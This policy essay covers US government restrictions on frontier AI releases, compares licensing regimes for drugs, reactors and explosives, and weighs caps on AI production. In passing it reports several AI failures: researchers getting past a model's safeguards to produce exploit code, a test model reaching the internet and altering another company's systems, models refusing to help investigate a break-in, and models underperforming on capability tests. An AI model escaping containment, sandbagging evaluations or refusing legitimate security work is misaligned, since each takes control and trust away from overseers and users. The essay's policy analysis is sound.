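The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got past Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, this bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic wanted its product back, but the government did not publish a competing analysis. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls,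 told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed it and did not need to.

The government lifted the restriction in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence for Mythos. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. Lutnick's letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to bring the licence back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

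### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had planned an ordinary public launch for GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked the company to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

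OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it opened the model to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and gave the government their names. It complained that this kept good tools from users and cyber defenders, and said the process should not become "the long-term default", as quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, after what it described as a green light from the government.

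### How an export licence can control a release

Export law mainly concerns goods and technology that leave the country, but it also treats giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can tell a company privately, in an "is informed" letter, that a certain transaction needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that officials have used these letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to particular buyers in China. The Anthropic letter, by contrast, covered every foreign person in the world.

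The export restriction was so broad that the export licence became, in effect, a licence to release the model at all. A company that cannot separate foreign users from American ones must either get the licence or offer the model to nobody. If the company could check every user's citizenship, it could have kept selling the model to Americans under the same letter. The exemption of 26 June, by contrast, worked as a licence for chosen users.

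The law probably does not allow this for a hosted model. Law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that Commerce published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 treating remote use of software as something other than an export. A bill now before Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think Commerce lacks it. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that users see Fable's answers but not its weights or code. Commerce could reply that a rival might use enough answers to copy the model's abilities by distillation, but the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct their source code. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before Lutnick withdrew the controls.

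The legal argument is stronger for open weights, at least before publication. Weights are the technology itself, and anyone who posts them on a public website is also giving them to foreigners. An export licence requirement could therefore stop an American developer from publishing them. But export rules exempt software that has already spread widely, and an order to the developer would not affect copies already downloaded. Anthropic, by contrast, could obey its letter within hours because every user depended on servers that it controlled or could cut off.

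### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework was complete. The next day officials went through it with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. The White House did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Two attendees said advisers had told the companies that the framework would leave out open-weight models for now, according to 高's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

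There is a good reason to keep the hacking test secret, since a developer who knew its contents could train a model to score below the threshold. That reason does not apply to who must be told of a decision, how long a review lasts or how a company can challenge it. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that even the list of trusted partners would stay private. Smaller companies had another reason to complain, because their largest competitors had read the rules and they had not. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

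The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In late September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which plans for independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). On 3 December the companies and the heads of the president's AI task force set the first deadlines for this nonbinding accord (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). The audits may improve safety, but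 they do not let officials decide whether any model is released.

### Whether this was licensing

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. The three episodes fit the definition of a licence to different degrees. The framework is secret, so its column in the table is based on the June order.

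| Part of a licence | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | August framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to get permission | Yes, for access by any foreign national | No, the government made a request | No |
| Result if officials do nothing | The models stay off | OpenAI may launch, but it chose to wait | The developer may launch |
| Refusal or withdrawal | Yes | Only by persuasion or a new order | Only by a new order |
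| Conditions | Three commitments | Approved partners first | Early access for the government |
| Penalty | Possible criminal charges | None stated | None in the order |

The Fable order meets every criterion, though unusually it arrived three days after the release it controlled. The GPT-5.6 request fails the legal test, but it was hard to refuse because the government had just shown it could shut a product down. Less than two weeks before receiving the request, OpenAI had seen a competitor lose its best products in an evening. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path set out in the June order.

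The framework itself puts pressure on developers to take part. Reddy notes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the test for whether a model is covered is classified, so a developer can learn the result only by taking part. The government also helps choose the early customers, which makes cooperation commercially valuable.

The Center for American Progress is therefore right about the pressure on companies with leading closed models, and a December account of the MONITOR Act still described approval before release as the administration's current practice. But "system" is too strong a word, because nobody has to apply, open-weight developers seem to be outside the review, and a company that doesn't tell the government about a model can launch it unless Commerce finds out and acts in time. Companies that cooperate also lack the usual protections of a licence. Spencer Fane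 found no criteria for bringing back the Fable controls, and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

Those protections matter more when officials may have a grudge. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company sought to bar the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers took the June letter as further punishment. The restriction on OpenAI two weeks later is evidence against that reading, but outsiders cannot settle the question because the government has not published its reasons. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and review by the courts. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend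 access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, also supported a power to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in law.

### What the delays cost and what they gained

Fable's users lost access for 18 days, and the public waited 13 days for GPT-5.6. A hosted model worth $9 billion a year to its users would be worth about $440 million over 18 days. The loss is smaller if people can use an older model instead, as Anthropic's customers could. Businesses that had built products on Fable had no warning. Spencer Fane points out that the interruption was longer than the outages for which contracts usually offer a credit, but shorter than those that might let a customer leave.

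Foreign users learned that Washington could cut off their access to US models without accusing them of wrongdoing. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, mocked a policy that would sell advanced chips to China but deny the best models to Britain. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner under the August framework. The UK government's review of its dependence on US models concerns the same risk of losing access.

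The main defence of the delays is that the models were safer afterwards. Anthropic trained a new filter with the government's help, and it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Altman said OpenAI had made many changes to GPT-5.6 during its talks with officials, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, which could reveal problems before customers depend on a product.

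The gain looks small for Fable. The filter closed one narrow gap, and government testers at CAISI judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic could have installed the filter while the model was running, although the company might have worked more slowly without the pressure. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. About two weeks after Fable returned, it was among the models that refused to help Hugging Face investigate a break-in on its systems. Claude Opus also refused, so the new filter may not have been the cause, but tighter filters make such failures more likely. The case for intervention is stronger for GPT-5.6, because a staged release let OpenAI make changes before the public relied on the model.

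### The case for including open weights

The review exempts open-weight models, whose release nobody can reverse. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new group, the Little Tech Association, against banning open models. MacCarthy also opposes a ban, but thinks open models should face the same safety checks as closed ones.

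MacCarthy's best example is Meta. Its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. It would be strange if publishing the weights exempted version 1.2 from a test that version 1.1 would have faced.

Critics reply that testing an open model is pointless because users can strip out its safeguards. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove them from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. That comparison is weak, because a developer keeps control of its own fine-tuning service. A better answer is for officials to test the model with its safeguards removed, before the developer commits to publishing it.

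MacCarthy also wants to ban open models that fail. He accepts that some people would evade the ban, as they evade gun laws, but argues that American law can reach the websites that distribute weights and the cloud companies that run them. This would keep banned models away from most businesses, but would be less effective against a well-equipped criminal group with a saved copy and its own machines. MacCarthy concedes that enforcing the ban at facilities abroad would require international cooperation.

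## Licences for drugs, nuclear plants and explosives compared

The US government restricted Fable 5 without published criteria or a right of appeal. Its older licensing regimes have both, and supporters of AI licences often cite them as proof that officials can control dangerous products without banning them. But those regimes license different things, and some are much better precedents for AI than others.

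### Drugs

Drug approval covers one product at a time. A company first tests a possible drug in the laboratory and on animals. Before giving it to people, the company needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and from a local review board. Human trials usually have three phases. The first checks safety in a small group, the second looks for the right dose in a few hundred patients, and the third uses a larger group to test whether the drug works. Companies have traditionally needed two large controlled trials before applying to sell a drug, according to Biotility's *Drug Development Overview*, though the FDA can accept one with supporting evidence.

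The company must show in its application that the drug is safe and effective for a stated use. Reviewers have 6 to 10 months to decide on a complete application, according to FDA's *Step 4*, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for invented or missing data. A company that disagrees with the decision can appeal.

Trials cost far more than the review. In 2016 Joseph DiMasi and colleagues used confidential company data to estimate that each approved drug cost $2.6 billion on average. In 2020 Olivier Wouters and colleagues estimated a median of about $1 billion from public filings. Both figures include the cost of failed drugs. The FDA's review fee was about $4.3 million in 2025. Selling an unapproved drug is a crime, and the FDA can withdraw its approval if a drug proves dangerous.

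### Nuclear plants

A nuclear plant needs approval at several stages. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can approve sites and standard reactor designs separately, before anyone decides which reactor to build where. A company then needs one permit to build the plant and another to run it, or a combined licence for both. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* lists what the company has to analyse, including earthquakes, the surrounding population, emergency plans and the reactor's response to hypothetical accidents. A combined licence also specifies the tests that the finished plant must pass before it can operate.

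TerraPower had waited two years when the NRC (2026) announced in March that it could build a new type of reactor in Wyoming. The company still needs an operating licence. The NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) give an average of 179,395 staff hours for certifying a design, or about $57 million at the 2024 rate of $317 an hour. Developers of advanced reactors now pay less than half that rate for some of the work, according to the NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies*. Preparing an application can cost much more. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it had spent over $500 million and 2 million hours of work compiling the information for its application (Canary Media's *A small modular nuclear reactor just got US approval*).

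The NRC can fine a company, or order its licence changed, suspended or revoked. Its *Enforcement Program Overview* says the agency can issue these orders even without a violation if it sees a danger to public health or safety. Its proposed fines for 2024 totalled only $188,000, according to its *Enforcement Program Annual Report*. A large plant can earn millions of dollars a week, so the threat of a shutdown is probably the stronger deterrent.

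### Explosives and dangerous pathogens

Explosives licensing mainly controls who handles explosives and where they are kept. Makers, importers and dealers need a licence, and most other people who receive explosives need a permit. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) checks the backgrounds of the people who run the business and of employees who handle explosives. An investigator then interviews the applicant and reviews the storage and record-keeping rules. ATF's *Apply for a License* estimates that a complete application takes about 90 days. Harbor Compliance's *Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF)* lists a $200 fee for manufacturers, who must also pay for secure storage.

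The law requires ATF to inspect explosives storage sites at least every three years, according to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. ATF carried out 3,101 compliance inspections in fiscal 2022, of which 2,470 found no violations and 12 led to revocation (ATF, 2023). Most licensing offences carry up to 10 years in prison under the U.S. Code.

The select agent rules cover certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, including anthrax, Ebola and ricin. A laboratory must tell officials which agents it wants, what work it will do and where, and who will have access. The FBI checks those people against its records, and inspectors visit the laboratory. The law calls this registration, but it is a licence in the sense used here because the laboratory can't start work until officials approve it.

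At the end of 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organisations and 8,902 approved people, and it had barred 18 people during the year. Approval can be slow. Twelve applications were pending from earlier years and three more arrived, but officials approved only seven, so at least five of the older ones were not approved that year. Violations can bring fines of up to $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organisation, or up to five years in prison (CDC's *Enforcement of Select Agent and Toxin Regulations*).

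The programme reports that since 2003, work with these agents in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among laboratory workers and no illness among the public. But vetting can't rule out a malicious insider. The FBI concluded that a scientist with authorised access at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

### The argument from analogy

The case for treating AI in a similar way has four premises:

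1. Some activities could harm other people so badly that compensation afterwards is not enough.
2. Governments license several of these activities, and the licences prevent much of the harm at a bearable cost.
3. Frontier AI models could cause harm of the same kind.
4. A licence would give officials similar practical control over AI models.

The first premise is widely accepted. Smith argues in *Developing Danger* that the case for licensing is strongest when a failure would "substantially, irreversibly, and noncompensably" endanger people who don't use the product. By that test, AI is closer to reactors, explosives and pathogens than to medicines, because a bad drug mainly harms the patients who take it. Whether the third premise holds depends on the model. The fourth depends on four properties that make the existing regimes enforceable.

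First, the goods are physical and can be counted. ATF officers compare an owner's stored explosives with the owner's records, according to an ATF document. *Select Agents and Toxins*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, exempts people who hold no more than 1 milligram of botulinum toxin or 1,000 milligrams of ricin. Second, the goods are hard to copy. A thief can't turn one stick of dynamite into a thousand. Pathogens are a partial exception, since they multiply, but growing them safely takes skill and equipment. Third, officials can measure the hazard, or at least estimate it from trials and engineering. Fourth, they can identify the user.

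| Property | Hosted model | Large training run | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical and countable | Partly, through servers and requests | Yes, through chips, buildings and electricity | No |
| Costly to copy | Only while the weights stay secure | Yes, though cheaper each year | No |
| Measurable hazard | Partly, by testing the finished model | Poorly, because the model doesn't exist yet | Partly, but users can change the model |
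| Identifiable user | Yes, if the provider checks | Yes, the developer | Not after download |

A hosted model resembles a licensed explosives store because its provider can check customers, keep records and stop supplying them. Dynamite is harder to steal because it is bulky and heavy, but model weights are as easy to copy as any other file, so the provider has to rely on computer security to prevent theft. A large training run is more like building a reactor, because it needs a site, a great deal of electricity and equipment that few companies can afford.

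Published weights lack most of these properties, and users can alter them after any official test. Weakened strains pose a similar problem under the select agent rules. Officials can exempt a strain that no longer poses a severe threat, but the exemption ends if someone restores its virulence. The same rule could apply to a model whose developer had removed dangerous knowledge. But restoring a strain's virulence takes laboratory work on a physical sample, whereas someone could retrain a model on a rented server without telling anyone.

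General-purpose models also differ from dynamite in what people make them for. The U.S. Code's *Importation, Manufacture, Distribution and Storage of Explosive Materials* (2017) defines explosives as materials whose "primary or common purpose" is to explode. That definition doesn't cover ammonium nitrate fertiliser by itself, although it was the main ingredient of the 1995 Oklahoma City bomb. Most frontier models are more like the fertiliser, because nearly all their users have harmless purposes. Licensing every user would therefore burden far more innocent people than explosives permits do.

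### What AI authors make of the comparison

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argue in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that simply copying drug approval would work badly for frontier AI. The product is hard to define, nobody knows the range of possible harms, and several companies may share responsibility for one system.

*Certified Safe* (2024) cites their paper but is more hopeful. It recommends seriously considering government approval for frontier AI, after several preparatory steps. It also notes that the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. That experience is only partly relevant, because each device has a defined medical use that reviewers can test, while a frontier model may be used for tasks as different as writing software and giving legal advice.

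Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, prefer a comparison with banking and insurance, where products change quickly and American law often regulates the company. They would regulate large AI developers the same way, using something like annual research spending to decide which ones the law covers. Their main objection to rules based on models is that training compute no longer tracks danger well. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, was small but beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, partly because it used more computing on each answer. Training compute is also awkward to measure, because officials would have to decide whether to count failed training runs or the computing that produced artificial training data.

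The disagreement is largely about whether the danger comes from the product or from the organisation that makes it. For risks such as a careless test that lets a model onto the internet, Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating the company is stronger, because those rules can cover its conduct before it has a finished model. For published weights, the product matters more, since a model from a careful company is just as dangerous once a criminal has a copy.

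For products that are hard to compare, Smith proposes that the developer publish a "safety case", an argument with evidence that its system is reasonably safe. The public would comment, the developer would respond, and the agency would judge whether the case was reasonable. Nuclear applicants already do something similar when they analyse hypothetical accidents. The weakness for AI is that publishing a full account of how a model might help make a biological weapon could itself be dangerous.

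### Controls on information

Model weights are information, so governments' attempts to control dangerous information may be a closer parallel. Even the select agent rules mostly do not cover information. A laboratory needs approval to hold the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus, but scientists published its complete genetic sequence in 2005 and anyone can download it.

Nuclear secrecy has the best record, though much of its success depends on how hard bomb materials are to make. American law treats nuclear weapon designs as secret as soon as they are created, even by people outside government. In 1979 officials won a court order to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. Another publication printed similar information six months later, and the government dropped the case. In a 1960s experiment at a US weapons laboratory, young physicists with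 no weapons experience had already produced a credible bomb design from public sources, but making enriched uranium or plutonium remained much harder.

Cryptography is a less encouraging example for supporters of control. In the early 1990s, US export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Investigators pursued the case for about three years but never charged him. PGP's supporters later printed its source code in books, which they could export legally, and people abroad scanned it back into computers. The government relaxed most of the export rules in 2000.

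Those controls also left a security problem behind. Companies had built deliberately weak encryption into products for foreign customers, and many systems still supported it years later. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force some modern websites and browsers to use it.

The closest parallel may be the plans for a 3D-printed pistol that a Texas group, Defense Distributed, posted online in 2013. Within days, the State Department told the group to take the files down, citing export law. By then people had downloaded about 100,000 copies, and others kept sharing them.

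These cases suggest that information controls work best when few people have the information and using it requires something scarce. Frontier weights meet the first condition until their developer publishes them. They partly meet the second, because the largest models need expensive chips, but a criminal can rent chips far more easily than obtain plutonium. The courts could also limit such controls. In 1999 a federal appeals court panel held that the encryption rules violated free speech, although the court later withdrew the opinion. Weights are harder to defend as speech because people can't read them the way they read source code.

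### Harmful approvals and costly delays

A licensing agency can err by approving a harmful product, or by refusing or delaying a useful one. Drug approval has the longest record of both mistakes.

In the late 1950s and early 1960s, a sedative called thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide. The US largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking for more evidence. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe.

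The economist Sam Peltzman published a critical study of that law in 1973. The number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year afterwards. He used earlier sales to predict how many drugs companies would have introduced without it, and attributed the drop to the law. He also found little sign that the new rules had kept out many ineffective drugs. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their drug spending.

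Critics found problems with both parts of the calculation. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and many of those that disappeared may have been minor variations on existing ones. Peltzman also judged effectiveness largely from sales, which show what doctors believed about a drug and may not show whether it worked. When the FDA had experts review older drugs it had approved on safety evidence alone, it eventually classed 1,051 of 3,443 products as ineffective.

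Comparing the US with Britain gives a better idea of the law's effect. Henry Grabowski and colleagues found in 1978 that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the US during the 1960s, but it also fell about threefold in Britain, which had not adopted the same rules. On those figures, American regulation could account for roughly a halving, and the rest had other causes. Peltzman was probably right that the law slowed innovation, but he seems to have overstated how much.

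From 1992 companies paid fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers and meet deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster reviews had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by giving patients earlier access to drugs. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life.

Approving drugs quickly also has risks. Nicholas Downing and colleagues found that 71 of 222 new treatments approved from 2001 to 2010 later had a serious safety problem or warning, and that these problems were more common among treatments approved close to a deadline. In one of the worst approvals, the FDA allowed the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Its maker withdrew it in 2004, and an FDA scientist and his colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the US. Hiring more reviewers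 may therefore be a safer way to shorten delays than tightening deadlines alone.

Regulators have a reason to prefer delay. The victims of a bad drug can be identified and may sue, but few people who die while a good drug is under review know that it might have saved them. Suppose a drug has a 95% chance of being safe and saving 10,000 lives over the next year, and a 5% chance of a hidden fault that would kill 20,000 people. Another year of trials would reveal whether the drug has the fault.

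expected lives lost by waiting = 0.95 × 10,000 = 9,500

expected lives lost by approving now = 0.05 × 20,000 = 1,000

Approving the drug now is clearly better. But an official who expects ten times as much blame for a death caused by the drug as for one caused by delay will count the 1,000 deaths from the drug as 10,000 and delay approval.

President Trump has accused the NRC of a similar bias. In May 2025 he ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months (White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025)). He complained in the order that the US had authorised 133 reactors from 1954 to 1978, but that only two authorised since then had entered commercial operation (Power Magazine's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026)). Regulation was only one possible cause of the decline, since electricity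 demand also grew more slowly and builders ran far over budget.

The NRC has argued that its reviews are a small part of the cost. Its *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* (2015) cites a company that had invested about $300 million in a design, of which $4 million was NRC fees. But those fees covered only discussions before the application. NuScale's $500 million shows that producing the evidence a regulator wants can cost far more than the fees, though a designer would have needed some of that evidence anyway.

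Even the new 18-month nuclear deadline would be far too slow for AI. A certified reactor design stays valid for 40 years, so an 18-month wait is short by comparison. Open models are only months behind closed ones, so if a closed model waited that long for approval, people could probably download a better open model before it launched.

Delay may also be more visible in AI than in medicine. Fable's customers knew what they had lost and could complain at once, which puts pressure on officials to approve quickly. The drug studies are most relevant to hosted models, because officials can withdraw them as they can a drug. If nobody could withdraw the product in the example, and its hidden fault would therefore kill a million people, approving it now would cause 50,000 expected deaths. Even an official with no fear of blame would then be right to wait.

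## Limits on how much AI may be produced

A production cap limits the amount or capability of AI that anyone may make, so it binds even a developer that meets every safety standard. Licensing systems like the FDA's and the NRC's have no such limit and can approve any number of drugs or reactors that meet their standards. If a government allowed four frontier training runs a year and six companies with perfect safety records each wanted one, two would have to wait, although all six could train under a licensing system. Officials would need a way to choose among them, such as an auction, a lottery or each company's past share.

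A licence is the better tool if officials can tell safe models from dangerous ones. A cap makes more sense if they can't, or if individually harmless models speed up AI progress so much that safety research and public institutions can't keep up. Many supporters call such limits "pacing". In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a set level of capability.

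### What to count

A cap needs a unit, and every candidate has a weakness.

| Unit | How officials could measure it | How producers could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Count sales and inspect data centres | Hide chips, or get more work out of each |
| Training compute | Check a developer's records against its chips and electricity use | Split a run into parts, use distillation or find better methods |
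| Number of models | Count training runs or releases | Build fewer, larger models, or call a new model an update |
| Capability | Test the finished model | Make it underperform on the test, or improve it afterwards |

Chips are the easiest to count because few companies make them, but the chips that train new models also run existing ones for customers, so a tight limit would make harmless uses more expensive. Limiting the number of models would achieve very little, since one huge model can be more dangerous than ten small ones. Capability is the measure most closely tied to danger, but nobody can test a model's capability until the model exists.

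Training compute is a compromise, because officials can check it in advance without understanding what the model can do.

### Taxes and caps

Instead of capping production, a government could tax each unit and let companies decide how much to produce. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares the two approaches. If officials knew exactly what production was worth to companies, they could set a tax that led to the same output as any cap. In practice they have to guess, and if they guess wrong, a tax leads companies to produce more or less than intended, while a cap keeps output at the chosen level but may cost companies much more than officials expected.

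Let *b* be how steeply the value of one more unit falls as output rises, and *h* how steeply the harm from one more unit rises. With straight-line curves, Weitzman's result is:

expected advantage of a tax over a cap = σ² × (b − h) ÷ 2b²

Here σ² is the variance of the officials' error about what production is worth. The tax is better if *b* is larger than *h*, and the cap is better if *h* is larger. Greater uncertainty increases the advantage of the better policy but doesn't change which one is better.

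Suppose officials set a tax they expect to hold output at 100 units, but companies value production more than officials thought and make 120. If harm rises gradually with output, the extra 20 units do little damage and benefit the companies' customers. But if reaching 110 units causes a disaster, a cap of 100 would have prevented it.

Whether a cap or a tax is better for a hazard that might suddenly become catastrophic depends on how much officials know about where the jump is. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and is equally likely to begin anywhere between 100 and 200 units. Each extra unit in that range adds 1 percentage point of risk, or $100 billion of expected harm. Because that figure is the same across the range, *h* is zero there and Weitzman's formula favours a tax. If officials know that the danger begins between 100 and 110 units, each unit in that range adds $1 trillion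 of expected harm and the units below it add none. A cap just below 100 is then much safer than a tax, because the harm from each extra unit rises so sharply at that point.

AI looks more like the first case, because experts disagree widely about which level of capability would be catastrophic. The better argument for a cap, which the formula leaves out, is that officials can hold capability near its present level without knowing where the danger begins. They can study the models people already use and raise the cap as they learn. Under a tax, any company or investor rich enough to pay could cross the danger point before anyone had found it, and the revenue could not undo the harm.

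### Drug quotas and the Montreal Protocol

The United States caps the production of some legal drugs. Each year the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) sets a total quota, in grams, for each of the most tightly controlled ones, including the painkiller oxycodone. It bases the quota on estimates of medical, scientific and export needs, and divides it among manufacturers. These companies also need a DEA registration, which works as a licence, but even a registered manufacturer with no violations may not exceed its share.

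The quotas did not stop the opioid epidemic. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2019 that the DEA had let oxycodone production rise by about 400% between 2002 and 2013 while overdose deaths climbed. The DEA made no large cut until 2017, when it reduced the oxycodone quota by 25%. It had based the quotas on estimated demand, which included the pills that doctors were overprescribing. An AI cap that officials adjusted to meet customers' demand would fail in the same way.

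Caps can also cause shortages or be blamed for them. When Adderall, a drug for attention disorders, became scarce in the US in 2022, many people suspected the quotas. The DEA and FDA replied that manufacturers had sold only about 70% of the amphetamine their quotas allowed and could have made roughly a billion more doses. The total cap was therefore not the problem, although one company could still have run short while another had unused quota.

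The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the more successful precedent. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Developed countries first had to freeze production and consumption at 1986 levels, then cut them by 20% from 1993 and by 50% from 1998. As the evidence of damage grew and substitutes improved, governments replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010 and received money to help them switch. The United Nations estimates that countries have eliminated nearly 99% of the chemicals the treaty bans.

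Members also agreed to stop trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which made staying out less attractive. A government can use both of Weitzman's instruments at once, as the US did when it combined the cap with a tax that began at $1.37 a pound in 1990.

Some producers cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that annual emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes after 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the discovery.

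A few companies produce most frontier AI, as was the case with CFCs, and this makes production easier to limit. But refrigerator makers could switch to other coolants and still sell refrigerators, while AI companies have no such substitute, because the ability that customers pay for is often the one that makes the model dangerous. Secret production is also harder to detect, because a training run doesn't release a gas that distant laboratories can measure, as CFC production does.

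### Compute ceilings and better training methods

The most detailed proposal for a global cap is a draft treaty published in 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and require official monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models that were safe.

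A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the limits by tracking chips. Countries would have to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A laboratory small enough to escape notice therefore could not quickly train a model above the limit.

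Like existing compute thresholds, a fixed ceiling weakens as training methods improve. Researchers measure this with effective compute:

effective compute = actual compute × efficiency of the training method

Suppose methods become three times as efficient each year and the cap stays at 10²⁴ operations. After two years, a run at the cap could achieve what would have taken nine times as many operations at the start. To keep capability constant, officials would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year.

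| Years after the cap begins | Effective compute under a fixed cap | Cap needed to hold capability still |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²² |

Shortly after the fourth year, the cap would have to fall below 10²² operations, the level at which the draft's monitoring begins. The 16 undeclared chips could finish a run of that size in under three weeks.

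The threefold figure is close to a 2024 estimate by researchers at Epoch AI and their colleagues, who found that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen by a factor of 2.8 a year. Their range of 5 to 14 months means that officials would have to cut the cap by 45% to 81% a year to keep pace. The study measured how well models predict text, so it missed many gains from later stages of training. Epoch AI also estimates how much better software has contributed to rising scores on its newer capabilities index, which combines many tests, by comparing those scores with data on training compute.

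These figures measure the cost of training a model to a given level of capability. The price of using a trained model has also fallen, but it is the wrong number for adjusting a training cap because it depends partly on competition and on cheaper ways of running the model.

MIRI's draft deals with the efficiency problem by also banning research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. A compute ceiling needs such a ban if it is to last, but the ban is also the most intrusive part of the plan, because a better training method may be a few pages of mathematics, which is harder for inspectors to track than chips.

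### Proposals in Congress

The SAFE AI Act draft is more flexible because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities, or the inputs to them, may grow. A limit on inputs such as training compute would not cover gains from better methods. If officials let each developer double its training compute every year while methods became three times as efficient, effective compute would still grow sixfold. A limit on capabilities would cover both kinds of progress, but officials would need a trusted way to measure capabilities and would often learn only after training that a model had exceeded the limit. The power could change before the bill is final. In November one sponsor, Don Beyer, said the authors were still seeking comments on the text, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

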